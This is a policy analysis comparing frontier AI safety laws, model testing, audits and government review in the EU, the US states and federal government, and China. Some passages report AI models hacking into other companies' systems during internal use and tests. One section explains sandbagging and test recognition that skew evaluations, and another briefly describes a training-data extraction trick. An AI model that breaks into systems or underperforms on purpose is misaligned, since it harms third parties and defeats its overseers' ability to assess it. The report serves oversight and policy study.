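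Before releasing a model, the signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification. It also includes all test results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves.

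| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set by the company, in any form | Set by the company, but measurable for the main risks |
| Decision to go ahead | Company describes how it reviews risks | Company goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable |
| Regulator receives | Summaries of internal-use assessments | Unredacted framework, and Model Report with redactions only where national security law requires them |
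| Public receives | Framework and risk summaries, with redactions | Summarized framework and Model Reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Regular updates | Framework review every year | Framework assessment every year; Model Report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

European officials therefore see far more than Californian officials, though the public may see less. A company that signs and follows the Code has still not conclusively proved that it complies with the AI Act.

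China's voluntary national technical standards include risk-management processes of this kind, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The binding Chinese rules the index mentions cover content labeling and incident reporting.

### Broken promises and weak ones

Two hypothetical companies in California each build a model that can break into well-defended computer systems without human help, and release it to everyone. Company A has broken the law because its framework promised that only vetted customers would get access to such a model. Company B's framework said only that senior managers would "consider whether further safeguards are appropriate", so it probably has not broken the law if they did consider this.

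The Attorney General can therefore penalize a company more easily for breaking a promise than for making a weak one. The law may encourage weak promises, because the Attorney General can enforce every precise commitment. Publication discourages them, because customers, journalists and rival companies can see that Company B has promised almost nothing, but they could already see this under the voluntary system.

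Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted to place the burden of proof on developers. California's rules fall short of this because a developer does not have to convince any official that its plans keep risks within acceptable limits. The EU Code comes closer because it requires a written justification, which the AI Office can read and question, but the company still first decides what level of risk is acceptable.

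Checking whether a company has kept its promises is also a problem. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### How complete the published frameworks are

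Companies' safety frameworks have become more complete as legal deadlines have approached, but in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that companies' practices fell short of the EU Code. Its reviewers found that companies still lacked basic elements such as measurable thresholds, independent oversight and clear triggers for safeguards.

Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. The institute's verdict was that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Its grades for safety frameworks, on the US school scale from A+ to F, were as follows:

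| Company | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| DeepSeek | F |
| Mistral | F |

The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it grades frameworks against a demanding standard. Mistral, a French company, received an F even though it had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Anthropic received the best grade, but the institute urged it to reverse changes in version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 allows such revisions if the company publishes and explains them.

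More broadly, transparency about foundation models declined in 2025 after improving the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The decline came before SB 53 took effect, so it is evidence about voluntary disclosure, not about the law's effects.

### Whether companies kept to them

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said the model had reached the "high" threshold but OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

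OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". According to a fuller version of the article, OpenAI said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to act independently over long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. A safety promise is hard to enforce if the company that made it can decide what it means on the day of release.

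A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's framework has a higher cybersecurity threshold, "critical", at which the company must have specified safeguards in place before it continues development. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune that the model, which OpenAI was using internally, appeared to meet that threshold. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project agreed. Both work for groups that want stricter rules, and neither had access to OpenAI's assessment.

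The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which state attorneys general sent in August, cites accounts that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several simultaneous evaluations and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The attorneys general concluded from "facts already in the public record" that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, which is close to the kind of enforcement that Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's confidential summaries had given California any warning.

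### Who should write the standards

On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals asked the US Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. The signers of the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), included Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the AI researcher Alexander Turner. They argued that the summer's incidents had shown the limits of transparency, because neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were following their own commitments. They also asked Congress to require independent evaluations and to leave states free to go further. The letter does not propose specific thresholds or safeguards, so a future regulator would have to choose them.

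In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend California's approach, which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Newsom commissioned the California report after vetoing S.B. 1047. Their main argument is that disclosure lets officials check companies' claims and learn which practices work, so that legislators can later write better rules than they could have at the start.

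This argument supports SB 53 more strongly as a first step than as a permanent system, and the law's defenders also present it as a first step. They write that it "should not be the final chapter", and want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and get enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

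The argument depends on officials being able to verify what companies disclose, and on the evidence reaching the people who write the next law. California is weak on both counts because its office receives summaries that companies write themselves, and the Act does not expressly provide for passing the internal-use summaries to the legislature. Companies' reports are also hard to compare because each company chooses its own thresholds, so one company's "high" risk may be another's "critical".

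Government standards would make companies' safety plans comparable, but they could become outdated quickly. A regulator that set cybersecurity thresholds in 2024 would have had to revise them repeatedly since. The EU Code offers a compromise in which a public body approves the method and companies set the limits.

In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, called on California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. The monitoring would look for conduct that could get past another organization's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. One expert told Fortune that the change might also protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Such an amendment would require monitoring by statute, so developers could no longer avoid it by leaving it out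 of their frameworks.

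## Testing models before release

The thresholds in a safety framework have no effect until someone tests a model against them with dangerous-capability evaluations. Almost all the specialists surveyed in 2023 supported these evaluations. Their support did not settle who should see the results or whether a bad result should stop the release, and the laws differ most on these two questions.

### From a threat to a decision

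An evaluation starts by identifying who might cause harm, how they might do it, and what currently prevents them. For example, a criminal gang might want to break into hospital networks but have no member skilled enough to find an unknown flaw in the software. A model that could find the flaw would remove that obstacle, so the evaluation should test for this ability.

The evaluators then build tasks that simulate the threat. For the gang, they might set up 50 small, isolated computer networks, hide a file in each and instruct the model to retrieve it. A program can check whether the model succeeded. Biological threats are harder to simulate, because it would be unsafe to have a model help make a real pathogen. Evaluators instead ask the model written questions about laboratory problems, or give harmless lab work to two groups of novices, only one of which can consult the model. The difference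 between the groups' success rates is the model's "uplift".

The evaluators then try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They give the model suitable software tools, let it work for hours, try different instructions and may train it further on similar tasks. They often use a version without the safeguards that make the public model refuse dangerous requests, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Testers check the safeguards separately by trying to get around them.

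The score is the share of tasks the model solves, and the threshold is the score at which the company has said it will act. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model gets into 22 of the 50 networks, or 44%. With only 50 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 50), or about 14 percentage points, so the model's underlying success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be from 30% to 58%. A cautious company would act well before the model scores 50%, which is why the EU's Code of Practice calls for a safety margin.

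The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will usually look harmless if evaluators try only once. An attacker who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). Even if 100 out of 100 attempts fail, the true success rate could be almost 3%.

Finally, the company decides whether to release the model as planned, add safeguards and test those, restrict the model to vetted customers, or hold it back. The decision depends on the model's score, how bad the harm would be, how well the safeguards work, and how much help an attacker could already get elsewhere.

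### Four requests and the law on each

A call for "mandatory testing" can mean that companies must run tests, that they must disclose the results, that a government must run the tests or see the full results, or that companies must not release a model that fails. A legislature can adopt the first requirement without the other three.

The EU has the most direct legal requirement to run tests. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The Code of Practice directs signatories to guard against eliciting too little of a model's ability and against letting the model deceive its testers. South Korea's act requires developers of very large systems to identify, assess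 and reduce risks throughout a system's life, but it does not mention dangerous-capability tests.

California, New York and Illinois require testing only indirectly, by holding large developers to their own frameworks. A developer that skipped a test promised in its framework would break the law, but no state specifies which tests a framework must include.

The states require more disclosure, but a large developer might publish a risk summary with a new model that reports only that the model "did not reach the high-risk threshold", without giving the score, the number of attempts or the version tested. Readers could not then repeat the calculations above.

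The EU is well ahead of California on government access to models and test results. Companies that follow the Code give the AI Office detailed test results in the Model Report. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. California's officials receive summaries of risk assessments for internal use, and the state has no program for running its own tests.

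Neither the EU nor any of the three states requires a company to get approval before releasing a frontier model. After a release, the European Commission can request under Article 93 that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. In the three states, a failed test bars a release only if the company committed to that in its own framework.

China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, and in practice a public chatbot needs this clearance before launch. But the assessment mainly concerns the content the service generates, not whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

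| | Tests | Disclosure to the public | Government access | Power to block release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2027–28 | Enacted indirectly, through the company's framework | Enacted: summaries | Enacted for summaries on internal use | Absent |
| European Union | Enacted | Voluntary, under the Code: summaries where needed | Enacted | No prior approval; enacted power to seek withdrawal |
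| United States, federal | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary | No licensing statute; the government has used export controls |
| China | Enacted, mainly for content | Absent for dangerous capabilities | Enacted | Enacted for public services |

### The CAISI agreements

According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), federal testing of frontier models began under the Biden administration, which set up a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Europe. That body, now CAISI, focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

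Earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

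In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. A few weeks later the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST described the work as "pre-deployment evaluations" but later took its announcement down, according to CIO Dive. The agreements are voluntary, so they let CAISI look for problems before a model is released but don't give it authority to make the company fix them.

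Officials were already discussing a larger role for the government. Some wanted it to have first access to new models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In May, President Trump backed away from an expected order, but he signed one on June 2, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

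### What the June order says

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to build a two-part review process.

The first is a classified benchmark that tests a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies use it to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, then decides whether a model has reached that level. The order's text gives CAISI no formal role, although it requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Department through NIST.

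The second part is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days are counted back from the planned release to the other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. A company that gave the government access on March 1 might give the model to partners on March 31 and to the public some weeks later. News reports often describe this inaccurately as a 30-day review before public release.

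The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide someone through making a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking might never qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it for biological risks under its own agreements, again only with the developer's consent.

The order also states that nothing in this section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials therefore cannot use the section as their legal basis for refusing a release, but it does not stop them from using powers that Congress granted in other laws.

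### Export controls and GPT-5.6

Ten days later, on June 12, the administration used one of those powers when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a version of the model for general use, only three days earlier, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defense think tank. RUSI attributes the controls to concerns about technologies essential to national security and to a dispute over a possible jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

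The government demanded that Anthropic cut off foreign access to its latest models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). In response, Anthropic withdrew the models entirely. US export rules can treat access by a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a company that can't reliably check its users' nationality may have to shut out everyone. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials then worked with Anthropic to improve the models' security before they became available again.

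The administration asked, but did not order, OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners first. Altman told staff in an internal memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI complied and launched a limited preview on June 26. It said publicly that this kind of government gatekeeping should not become the norm because it kept advanced tools from the people who defend computer systems.

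On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called "the green light" for a broad launch, and the company released the model the next day. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline, but would not describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies.

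The administration decided to show the framework only to companies taking part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was expected to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider leaks during the government's review. It was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On September 10 the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

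Officials have a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and an attacker could learn which hacking abilities worry the government most. But the administration could publish the procedure, including who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can challenge the outcome, without revealing any test.

The federal government was seeing more of the companies' models but publishing less about them. In June, officials directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

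### Whether release depends on approval

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer on December 4, 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* had reached a similar conclusion earlier. The center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but its argument rests mainly on public statements by the government and the companies.

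Those statements support much of the claim. Anthropic lost access to its market within days of a launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI changed its launch plan at the government's request and waited for a favorable decision before releasing the model broadly. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could get early access to new models from both developers. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

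A company may legally release a frontier model without asking the government, but a leading US developer whose model has strong cyber capabilities has reason to wait for the government's agreement, because officials have shown that they can make it withdraw the model. The government therefore has, in effect, an informal veto over some releases. This falls short of a licensing system, in which every covered developer would have to apply, a public standard would govern the decision, and a company could appeal a refusal.

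The best-documented cases come from two companies in June and July, so they provide little evidence of how officials treat less capable models or smaller developers. Export controls can keep a hacking tool from foreign users, but they are poorly suited to dangers that arise from a developer's own use of its model.

The episode is a mixed result for researchers who wanted governments to be able to stop a dangerous release. The government acted quickly, without a new statute, on a risk it took seriously. But no law requires it to review the next model, so it could stop acting just as easily.

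### Three bills on testing and approval

Three proposals in Congress would replace this arrangement with statutory rules: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
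|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed, as a discussion draft |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval for each advanced model | Government-set safety standards |
| Test before internal deployment | None described by Hashim and colleagues | None described by Hashim and colleagues | Yes |
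| Who can block | Government | Government, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary |

Independent verification organizations are outside bodies that would examine models and report to the regulator. The government would not need to hire a large testing staff if it used them, but it would depend on the quality of their work.

MONITOR would change what happens when nobody makes a decision. If evaluators need another month to understand a strange result, a licensing rule keeps the model unreleased until they finish, while a rule that only lets officials block a model allows the company to go ahead unless someone acts in time. Licensing therefore comes closest to placing the burden of proof on developers, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted.

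The FRONTIER Act would let officials block a model without first setting standards for it to meet. This flexibility is useful when the science is changing quickly, but a developer could not know in advance which result would lead to a ban, and officials would have to justify each ban from scratch. The bill's first version, H.R. 9925, scaled its requirements to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

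Hashim and colleagues describe only one of the three, SAFE AI, as requiring tests before internal deployment. MONITOR requires approval before release, so by their description a company could use an unapproved model for its own research. OpenAI was internally using the model behind the summer's Hugging Face break-in, so a review shortly before public release would have come too late. In its September letter to the Senate, the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for models to be examined before deployment "both internally and externally".

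Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, officials could halt a model without the full system of tests they should use to decide when to do so. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. One of its three House sponsors is a Republican.

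Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed mandatory evaluation of models by the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. Those laboratories already employ people with security clearances and experience handling dangerous knowledge.

### What a test can miss

Critics of mandatory testing point out that an evaluation can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. The evaluators may have chosen the wrong tasks, made too few attempts or stopped before finding the best instructions. Users may later connect the model to better tools, or train it further if its weights are public. A model can therefore become more dangerous after passing its tests, even if the developer doesn't change it.

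Longer and better elicitation reduces this problem, as do safety margins and repeated tests after release. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, officials have solid grounds for restricting it, but they have weaker grounds for calling it safe if it fails. Legislators therefore have firmer evidence for a power to block a model after a bad result than for a license granted after a good one, and officials should be able to withdraw any license. Withdrawal does not work for an open model that people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open models.

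The model may also behave differently during a test. Evaluation tasks often look artificial, and developers have seen models write in their reasoning that a scenario appeared to be a test. A model that recognizes a test may act more cautiously than it would with a real user. It might also deliberately do badly on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. Either behavior would make the score misleadingly low, and adding more tasks would not correct it.

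Evaluators can make this harder by building tests from realistic work, comparing the results with the model's conduct after release, and examining its reasoning and internal activity for signs that it is holding back. They can also train the model briefly on the task, which may bring out an ability it had not shown. None of these methods is certain to work. Realistic tests can also be dangerous, because giving a model real tools and an internet connection lets it cause real damage. Forlini reported that after OpenAI's incident, Anthropic confirmed three cases in which its own models had hacked into other companies.

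For these reasons, testing works better as one safeguard among several than as the sole condition for release. Tests that companies run themselves have the same weaknesses, so these weaknesses are not a reason to leave testing to companies. They also strengthen the case for giving outsiders the details of a test, because a one-line summary omits the choices that could have produced a falsely low score.

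### Staff, delay and competition

Governments need qualified staff to test models. The June order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have and how they would divide the technical work. It also warned that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract hackers. According to CIO Dive, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology complained that AI and cybersecurity were not core competencies of the Treasury Department, which the order put in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws. He blamed earlier cuts to the government's cybersecurity agencies.

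The number of reviews might be manageable. If five developers each submitted four models a year for 30 days, the reviews would total 600 days, with fewer than two under way at a time on average. Agencies would have more difficulty when three companies planned launches in the same month, or when a model needed far longer than 30 days. Outside verification organizations, as in FRONTIER and MONITOR, could do some of this work. SAFE AI's evaluators would be based inside the companies and could start long before a launch, but the government would have to compete with those companies to recruit them.

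Delaying a release can harm safety as well as business. In its complaint about GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that hospitals, utilities and software companies could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses. Early access for trusted partners partly addresses this, which is the stated purpose of the partner scheme in the June order, but its effect depends on who is admitted. A large bank is more likely to become a trusted partner than a volunteer who maintains widely used free software.

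Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know the framework's thresholds, which models it covered or who the trusted partners were, and that smaller developers were unhappy. Large companies had seen the rules and could plan around them. Businesses that receive a new model weeks early also gain an advantage over their rivals, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described strong demand for places in the partner program.

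High thresholds, like those in the state laws, would exempt most small developers, and a published procedure would let the rest prepare for review. Each review would still cost smaller companies more relative to their size, which is a reason for the government to pay for the tests or run them itself, as SAFE AI proposes.

A government could also use an approval power for political ends. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the other. It also points out that the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. The center still accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily. It wants mandatory disclosure of any such decision,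 court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule it.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticized a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim wrote in October that the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. A statute could therefore leave the government less able to block a release if it replaced broad existing powers with narrower ones.

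## Independent audits and outside access

When a developer tests its own model and writes the public summary, readers can't tell whether it left out a bad result, so researchers have asked for independent checks. Almost all the specialists surveyed in 2023 wanted outside audits before deployment, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted auditors on site from the start of development.

Illinois has enacted a law requiring audits starting in 2028, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. Neither the law nor the promise expressly requires an outsider to test a model before its release.

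### What an auditor can check

If a developer's safety framework promises that only vetted customers can use its model for advanced hacking, an auditor could examine this promise in several ways.

In a **model audit**, the auditor tests the system, for example by opening an ordinary account and trying to make the model break into a practice network. In a **governance audit**, the auditor studies how the company makes decisions, by interviewing the safety team to find out whether it could have delayed the last launch. In a **compliance audit**, the auditor compares the company's conduct with its framework and the law, perhaps by checking the vetting records of 100 customers.

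A company with perfect vetting records would pass the compliance audit even if any user could trick the model into helping with an attack.

| Type of audit | Main question | Evidence needed | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Is the system dangerous, and do its safeguards work? | The model, ideally including a version without safeguards | Poor security or unsafe internal use |
| Governance | Can the company notice a danger and act on it? | Staff, internal records and board papers | An ability that nobody has tested for |
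| Compliance | Did the company follow its framework and the law? | The unredacted framework and records of what staff did | A framework that promises too little |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for combining these. It recommends that auditors have deep access to non-public information and assess the whole organization, including internal deployment, information security and how managers make safety decisions. It also proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels", because two auditors can both issue a clean report after very different amounts of work. The scale runs from a short audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

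### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois requires audits only of large frontier developers, so smaller developers are exempt regardless of how capable their models are. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party for an annual audit starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

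Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). This rule would exclude an auditing firm that owned shares in the developer. It can hardly bar the developer from paying the auditor, since the Act requires the developer to hire one.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI does not yet have detailed rules defining such standards, as financial auditing does, so the first auditors will have considerable freedom to decide what a proper audit involves.

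The auditor must examine whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and has adequate internal controls for doing so. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Because the Act requires a developer to follow its own framework, the auditor must also check whether it has done so.

The Act requires a compliance audit with elements of a governance audit. The auditor does not have to decide whether the company set its danger thresholds low enough, so a company that promised little could still get a clean report. Crowell & Moring describe the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", and a good auditor will read the risk assessments closely, but the conclusion the Act requires is about compliance.

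The Act also sets requirements for the auditor's access, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026). To reach a sound conclusion, an auditor would need at least the unredacted framework, the full assessments behind the published summaries, incident records and interviews with staff. California's law gives outsiders no right to see such material unless an investigation is under way. An auditor who wanted to repeat the company's tests would also need the model, preferably without its safeguards.

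Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a version of it, though the law firms describe this step differently. According to Levi and colleagues, the developer publishes a redacted copy with a summary and sends it to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General. Crowell & Moring write that the developer publishes a "high-level summary" and gives the two offices the report on request. If the second description is right, officials will see only the public summary unless they request the report. Either way, the public will not see the complete report. The developer must keep it for the life of the model plus five years, so investigators can consult it after an accident.

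A bad report does not prevent a company from releasing its next model, though it would give the Attorney General a documented list of violations. The first reports may also contain little, because the framework duty begins on the same day as the audit duty, and an auditor who starts in January 2028 will find almost no record of compliance with an Illinois framework. But California's rules will have applied for two years by then, and most companies will probably use much the same framework in both states. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the deadline.

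Law firms see the Act as a change in regulatory approach. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with earlier laws that rely on developers' own documents and compliance reports. OpenAI endorsed the bill, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country".

### California, New York and the EU

California and New York do not require an annual independent audit, as Morrison Foerster point out. Both states only require large developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, so a developer that used none could probably comply by saying so. New York's new office can make some rules, but the law does not require it to introduce audits.

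The EU's Code of Practice is closer to the 2023 request, because companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model's systemic risks before release, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. As long as so few organizations can do this work, companies may be able to use the second exception often.

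Signatories also agree that, after release, they will give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is much deeper access than ordinary customers have. The commitment is voluntary, but the AI Act lets the Commission appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

### The White House accord

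The accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary. Its text, which President Trump posted on his social media site, has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Six executives signed it alongside Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. According to the passages in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

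1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
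4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

Large banks use a similar arrangement, in which some teams manage risks, others check their work, and an outside auditor and the board oversee both. The accord goes further than the state laws in one respect, because its controls apply during training, while the laws require reports at release. This matters because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during tests over the summer.

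The external auditor, however, checks only whether the controls operate as the company intended, and controls can do that and still be too weak. The auditor's findings go to the board, and the four commitments do not include publishing them or sending them to the government.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. The text leaves room for a later law, saying "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump also considered a board of about ten people to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on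 Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a step toward self-regulation but noted that it left open other questions about governing frontier AI.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

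| Deadline | Voluntary commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

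The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The four commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. The commitments also don't define independence, specify how much access an auditor gets or set out what happens if a company's controls fail.

Auditors of technology companies have complained about these gaps. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Audit firms like these would profit from rules that favored established auditors, and Desai's company sells AI assurance services.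 Their complaint is still reasonable, because a thorough audit costs more than a superficial one and the accord gives a company no reason to pay the difference.

### Researchers who test without an invitation

Auditors work with the company's consent, but academics and hobbyists find many flaws by testing public products without asking. In 2023, for example, researchers discovered that telling ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

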